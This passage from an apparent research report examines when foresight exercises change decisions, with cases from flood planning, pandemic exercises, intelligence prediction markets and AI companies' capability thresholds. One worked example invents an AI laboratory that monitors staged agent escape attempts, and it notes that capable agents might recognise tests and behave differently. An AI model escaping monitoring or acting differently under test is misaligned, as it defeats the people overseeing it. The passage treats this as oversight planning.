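| Kodak's digital study, 1981 | Kodak | How to move beyond film | Kodak's managers | None known | Managers tracked film's decline | Benefiting |
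| OTA's lie detector review, 1983 | Congress | Whether to restrict the tests | Congress | No | Through the public record | None |
| Future Flooding, 2004 | Chief scientific adviser | Flood strategy and budget | Environment ministry and Treasury | No | Outside evaluation, 2008 | None clearly, though the effect on flood damage is unknown |
| Spectrum project, 2004 | Chief scientific adviser | None in particular | No department took charge | No | Outside evaluation, 2008 | Deciding |
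| Exercise Alice, 2016 | Chief medical officer | How to prepare for MERS | Health department | 12 actions, but no owner | No | Committing resources |
| Exercise Cygnus, 2016 | British government | How to cope with pandemic flu | Several departments | 22 lessons and a board | Yes, but the board stopped meeting for a year | Committing resources |
| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | US health department | How to run a pandemic response | Health department, with little money or power over others | No | Covid-19 came first | Deciding |
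| *Global Trends*, to 2021 | Intelligence officials | None in particular | The president | No | No | Deciding |
| Singapore's national scenarios | Prime minister's office | Ministries' plans and budgets | Ministries | No | Not in public | Unclear |
| Anthropic's weapons threshold, 2023–25 | Anthropic | How to protect new models | Anthropic | Yes | Mostly by Anthropic | Committing, in part, because contractors' filters were off |
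| OpenAI's cyber threshold, 2025–26 | OpenAI | Whether to keep training a model | OpenAI | Partly | By OpenAI | Committing, in part, because safeguards were unfinished |
| Britain's AI scenarios, 2023–26 | The government's science office | Any department's AI policy | Every department | No | Not in public | Unclear |
| RAND's AI exercises | RAND | None in particular | The players, in their real jobs | No | No | Deciding |

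Foresight changed decisions most clearly in the lie detector review, the flood project and the two AI companies' thresholds. In each case the work addressed a decision that someone had to make anyway, and it reached a body with the power and money to make it. Neither condition guarantees success. Britain's health department had the power and money to act on Exercise Alice but did not finish a briefing paper.

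Counting rows in the table proves little, because it includes only documented cases. The contrast between the flood and spectrum projects is more informative, because the same programme produced both. But the flood project came soon after a disaster, when a ministry was already writing a strategy, so the comparison can't separate the effect of public alarm from that of a pending decision.

Only the AI companies had agreed in advance on a response detailed enough for outsiders to compare with what they did. The evidence for this practice is promising, but it comes from two companies in one industry.

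### Accurate forecasts that hardly anyone used

American intelligence agencies had good forecasts but made almost no use of them, which suggests that poor quality is not the only reason foresight fails to change decisions.

From 2010 to 2020 the agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network. Staff traded points on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a certain date. A price of 0.6 points for a contract that paid one point for "yes" implied a chance of about 60 per cent. Around 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts, which proved more accurate than those in traditional intelligence reports. One official estimated that finished reports cited the market only 10 to 20 times in total.

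A research programme that ran from 2010 to 2015 did even better by asking people for probabilities directly and giving more weight to the best forecasters. The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why the agencies made so little use of these tools (*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, 2022). None knew of any attempt to put the programme's forecasts into a finished report.

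Fifteen of the 25 cited bureaucratic obstacles, 14 cited a lack of interest among decision-makers, and 12 cited ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only two mentioned difficulty of use, and only two mentioned a lack of transparency.

The main bureaucratic obstacle was that no office was responsible for getting the market's forecasts into reports. The National Intelligence Council took on the job, then handed it back to the research agency that had helped launch the market. That agency decided that running a finished system was outside its mission, and the funding ran out in 2020. One interviewee said that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible". Other interviewees suspected that managers feared a permanent record of their mistakes, or disliked a system that gave a junior analyst's view the same weight as theirs.

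The lack of interest was partly reasonable. One interviewee said that major foreign policy choices seldom depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 per cent. Another thought the tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that a forecast rarely shows what difference a decision would make.

The interview counts are rough. Samotin and colleagues based them on a question about how to make future forecasting programmes permanent, which is not quite the same as asking why these programmes failed. They also recruited mainly people with links to forecasting projects. The difference between 15 and 12 therefore means very little, though the much larger drop from 12 to two is probably real.

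The interviewees' favourite remedy was a senior champion who would ask to see the crowd's forecast and, ideally, controlled a budget. This is plausible, but nobody gave an example of a champion who had saved such a system. Fifteen of the 25 also wanted a rule requiring analysts to cite the forecasts and explain any disagreement. Opponents of the rule expected analysts to treat it as a formality.

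A rule requiring foresight may have little effect if nobody enforces it. Since 1974 the US House of Representatives has required nearly all its standing committees to do forecasting in their own fields. Some interviewees in the School of International Futures' 2021 study for the UK Government Office for Science thought very few committees do so, because nobody holds them to account.

The same may be true outside intelligence agencies. Former Good Judgment Project member mwstory writes in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* that the few organisations that set up their own forecasting systems have mostly abandoned them. This is one practitioner's impression rather than a count.

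### What the research on success conditions rests on

Researchers have published many lists of the conditions foresight needs in order to influence decisions. The lists overlap a good deal, but most are based on the same kind of case, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the cases were more varied.

The most sceptical review is the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), written by RAND researchers. They examined 52 studies that evaluated scenario work and found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims made about it. Only one study, the survey by Phelps and colleagues, had concretely measured the effect on an organisation's performance. None had thoroughly tested whether scenarios lead to robust strategies by checking how the organisations later fared. Based on this limited evidence, the review suggests involving users in building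 the scenarios, and reports a proposal for independent watchdogs to monitor how governments respond to forecasts. It also warns that public bodies often struggle to identify a single client, because several ministries share the problem.

In *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (2020), Frith and Tapinos looked more closely at what happens inside a workshop. They combined published accounts with three workshops that Frith had run in England's National Health Service. They used realist synthesis, a method for finding out in what circumstances something works and for whom, instead of whether it works on average. A camera in a car park, for example, might deter a thief who fears being caught, or remind a driver to lock the car, so its effect depends on who notices it.

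They identified eight helpful conditions: uncertainty about the future, a culture of learning, support from leaders, enough time, a safe place to disagree, a continuing process, a varied group and suitable personalities. They searched for further evidence and found none for uncertainty or a continuing process. They concluded that they could not name any set of components that every exercise needs. They treated a change in how participants thought as success, but such a change may never affect a decision. Frith had designed the workshops around an early version of the theory, so they were not an independent test of it.

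Both reviews cite the same failed exercise, which Hodgkinson and Wright described in 2002, but they draw different lessons from it. The European Environment Agency's review concludes that managers may reject scenarios containing threats for which they see no workable response. Frith and Tapinos attribute the failure to the chief executive's relationship with the senior managers, and conclude that people need to feel safe. Both lessons may be right, but since one failure can support either, researchers need to study many more failures to tell which conditions matter.

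Studies of foresight in government have mostly left out failures. The School of International Futures chose eight countries from a list of 16 governments and the European Union, and one of its four criteria was how much foresight already influenced policy there. George (2025), in *Embedding Strategic Foresight into Strategic Planning and Management*, drew 27 recommendations from four functioning foresight units, in Singapore, Flanders, the European Commission and the US Government Accountability Office. He used about six hours of interviews with six officials, his own experience and earlier research. The first unit produced 13 recommendations, and the others added seven, four and three. George takes the falling numbers as a sign that he had found nearly everything, but another four successful units would not show what unsuccessful ones lack. UNPOG's 2026 brief organises its advice under the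 same four headings as George's, in very similar words, so it should not count as separate support.

Several foresight efforts failed despite having the features these studies recommend. Permanent secretaries led the horizon scanning programme that Britain launched after the Day review, and it was based in the Cabinet Office, but MPs called it an echo chamber. The study for the Government Office for Science cites *Global Trends* as an example of the regular reports that effective systems produce, but the series is not known to have changed a budget, and the US government cancelled it four years later. The study also says the key to Shell's success was that its scenarios fed into decisions, but most of the company's decision centres were not acting on them before the embargo.

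ANZSOG's *Using strategic foresight as evidence in policymaking* (2026), a summary by a school for public servants in Australia and New Zealand, sets out De Vito and Taffoni's three requirements for policymakers to accept foresight as evidence. The methods should be open and the findings tested against several futures (robustness), the exercise should suit its setting (appropriateness), and the choice of participants and questions should not favour one group (inclusivity). This is a sensible standard for quality, but quality does not ensure that foresight is used. Agencies ignored the crowd forecasts despite their excellent record of accuracy. In earlier work, De Vito and Taffoni found that governments used foresight piecemeal, mostly to set agendas and draft policies, which suggests that its use declines around the stage when governments have to commit money.

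The OECD (2019) lists five requirements for effective foresight: demand, capacity, institutions, embeddedness and feedback. Feedback is probably the hardest to meet because, as the OECD has since acknowledged, nobody has fully developed a way to evaluate how foresight affects decisions. Governments have plenty of material to evaluate, since the OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025 alone.

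### The conditions, ranked by strength of evidence

Drawing on both this research and the cases, the list below ranks the conditions from the best supported by evidence to the least. This order may differ from how much each condition matters.

| Condition | Best evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A waiting decision, and a body with the power and money to make it | The flood project succeeded where the spectrum project failed | Exercise Alice reached such a body and still failed |
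| A named owner for follow-up | Exercise Alice, the spectrum project and the crowd forecasts all lacked one | Few cases document an owner who succeeded |
| A response agreed beforehand | Dated documents from Anthropic and OpenAI | Only two companies, which can rewrite the agreement |
| An outside check on follow-up | Committees reportedly ignored the 1974 House rule, which nobody enforced; Anthropic changed its position five days after METR's review | Anthropic was already moving that way |
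| Users help to do the work | Workshops and experiments show changed thinking | Little evidence of changed decisions |
| A senior champion | Interviews with officials | Champions leave, and some programmes failed despite having one |
| A permanent unit at the centre of government | Admired systems such as Singapore's | Central programmes have failed too |

The four best-supported conditions concern what happens around a foresight study, which could itself be quite ordinary. This may be partly because some conditions are easier to document than others. An inquiry can easily establish that nobody was responsible for an action, but not how safe people felt in a workshop, because nobody records that.

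Making people feel safe to speak may also conflict with outside checks. People speak more freely when no one will quote them, and some intelligence officials seem to have avoided the crowd forecasts because they feared creating a record of their errors. An organisation can reduce the conflict by keeping the discussion private and publishing only the resulting actions.

### Close to decision-makers or independent of them

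Much of the advice is that foresight teams should be both close to decision-makers and independent of them. George wants foresight experts to be in the highest strategy teams and to be "unpartisan, neutral and unbiased". The study for the Government Office for Science recommends units near the heart of government and names independence as an important feature of successful ones. Robinson, Schoen and colleagues explain in *Policy lensing of future-oriented strategic intelligence* that these aims conflict because governments hand foresight to professionals to improve it, but the professionals and their quality control are then distant from policymakers.

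Being close to decision-makers helps a foresight team choose relevant subjects. An official at Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures told George that sitting inside the Strategy Group gives the team a much better sense of the big questions the government is struggling with. But a team that depends on the people it advises may find it hard to tell them what they don't want to hear, and in Singapore, such closeness did not prevent the housing and transport shortages of the 2000s.

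Independence helps a team study subjects before anyone asks about them. Policy Horizons Canada began work on social trends while ministries were still interested mainly in the economy and national security, so it had a framework ready when they became more interested in social trends. UN DESA, the United Nations department for economic and social affairs, advises balancing work that leaders request with work the team starts itself. Too much independence can make a team's work easier to ignore. No government has to respond to RAND's AI exercises, for example.

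Finland divides foresight between its ministries and Sitra, a separately funded organisation that reports directly to parliament. According to the OECD, Finland's experience suggests that foresight works best within ministries' existing structures, and that too much central control makes it slow and detached from practical problems. In Wales, a 2015 law requires public bodies to consider the long term, and a Future Generations Commissioner, supported by the Auditor General, monitors whether they do. This separates monitoring from policymaking, but not completely, because ministers appoint the commissioner. The OECD describes these arrangements but does not show that they led to better decisions.

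Organisations can also divide the work by stage. The European Environment Agency's review cites a comparison of climate scenario exercises, which found that close collaboration with users was most valuable at the beginning and the end. Officials could therefore choose which decision the exercise should inform at the start and help design the response at the end, leaving the analysts to work alone in between. Someone outside both groups could check what happened afterwards. For the pump maker, the board would say that it must decide about the foundry by June, the engineers would write the scenarios without the sales director supervising them, and the bank lending the money would ask in September what the board had done.

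### Two worked examples

The examples below apply the four best-supported conditions to an AI laboratory and an employment ministry. Both organisations and all the figures are invented. The laboratory's scenario resembles events that AI companies disclosed in 2026. The ministry's scenario comes from *Rethinking Evidence Use* (Taffoni, 2026), which points out that governments paid for courses in coding and IT support because past data showed rising demand, and that generative AI now does some of those tasks.

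| Part of the plan | AI laboratory | Employment ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | An AI agent gets out of its test environment and uses company systems for days before anyone notices | AI takes over most junior IT work, and people finish training for jobs that no longer exist |
| Observable sign | How many of 100 staged escape attempts the monitoring system misses each month | The number of advertised junior IT jobs each quarter |
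| Trigger level | Six or more misses | A fall of 30 per cent in a year, two quarters running, while all job adverts fall by less than 10 per cent |
| Named owner | The head of security, with a named deputy | The director of training, with a named deputy |
| Agreed action | Cut agents off from the internet and company passwords until the system passes a new test | Move £30 million, half the budget for these courses, to other courses that colleges are ready to teach |
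| Deadline | Four hours | Before the next intake, and within six months |
| Published check | The outside evaluator that stages the attempts reports within 30 days whether access stopped in time | The national auditor reports within nine months where the money went |

The laboratory needs a trigger that catches a bad monitoring system without often stopping work for a good one. If work stops whenever the system misses six or more of 100 escape attempts, a good system that misses 2 per cent on average would cause a needless stoppage in about 1.5 per cent of tests. A bad system that misses 10 per cent would set off the trigger in about 94 per cent of tests. With monthly tests of a good system, the laboratory would have about a 17 per cent chance of at least one needless stoppage in a year. Weekly tests would find problems sooner but raise that chance to about 56 per cent.

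These calculations assume that the staged attempts resemble real ones. If the evaluator stages only escapes that people have already thought of, the system could pass every month and still miss a new method. Capable agents might also recognise a staged test and behave differently in it.

The plan could also fail if the people involved weaken it. The head of security needs the authority to cut access without asking the chief executive, but a chief executive with a product launch next week may take that authority away or raise the trigger to ten misses. Publication would expose the change but couldn't prevent it. The evaluator depends on the laboratory for its logs, as METR depends on Anthropic for data, so the laboratory could redact the most useful parts. If the laboratory uses some of its agents to monitor the others, cutting them all off could also leave it with less monitoring when it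 needs more. A rehearsal would probably reveal that problem, and the laboratory could then exempt the monitoring agents.

The ministry has to decide how sure it should be that the junior jobs have gone for good before it moves the £30 million from IT training to other courses. Each course costs £5,000 a person, so the money pays for 6,000 places. If the jobs have gone for good, perhaps 20 per cent of IT trainees will find work, compared with 50 per cent on the other courses, so moving the money would put 1,800 more people in work. If the fall is temporary, 60 per cent of IT trainees would find work, and moving the money would put 600 fewer people in work. Moving it is worthwhile if the chance that the jobs have gone for good is above 25 per cent (600 ÷ 2,400), so the ministry should not wait until it is certain.

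The trigger could fail in the most serious version of the scenario. The condition about all job adverts prevents an ordinary recession from setting it off. But if AI reduced hiring across the whole economy, all adverts might fall by more than 10 per cent, and the trigger would not go off. The ministry could add a second trigger, such as the share of its own trainees in work six months after finishing, although that figure would arrive later.

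Even if the trigger works, colleges may have three-year contracts that prevent the ministry from moving the money. The finance ministry may treat the cancelled places as a saving and keep the £30 million. Members of parliament with a threatened college in their district may persuade the minister to delay quarter after quarter. The ministry could deal with the first two problems in advance by putting a break clause in the contracts and getting the finance ministry's written agreement. It has less protection against a minister who changes the plan or a new government that drops it.

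The auditor's check is also limited to where the money went, and doesn't cover whether the trainees found work. The director of training could pass it by moving all £30 million on time, even if the money went into bookkeeping courses a year before AI took over most bookkeeping.
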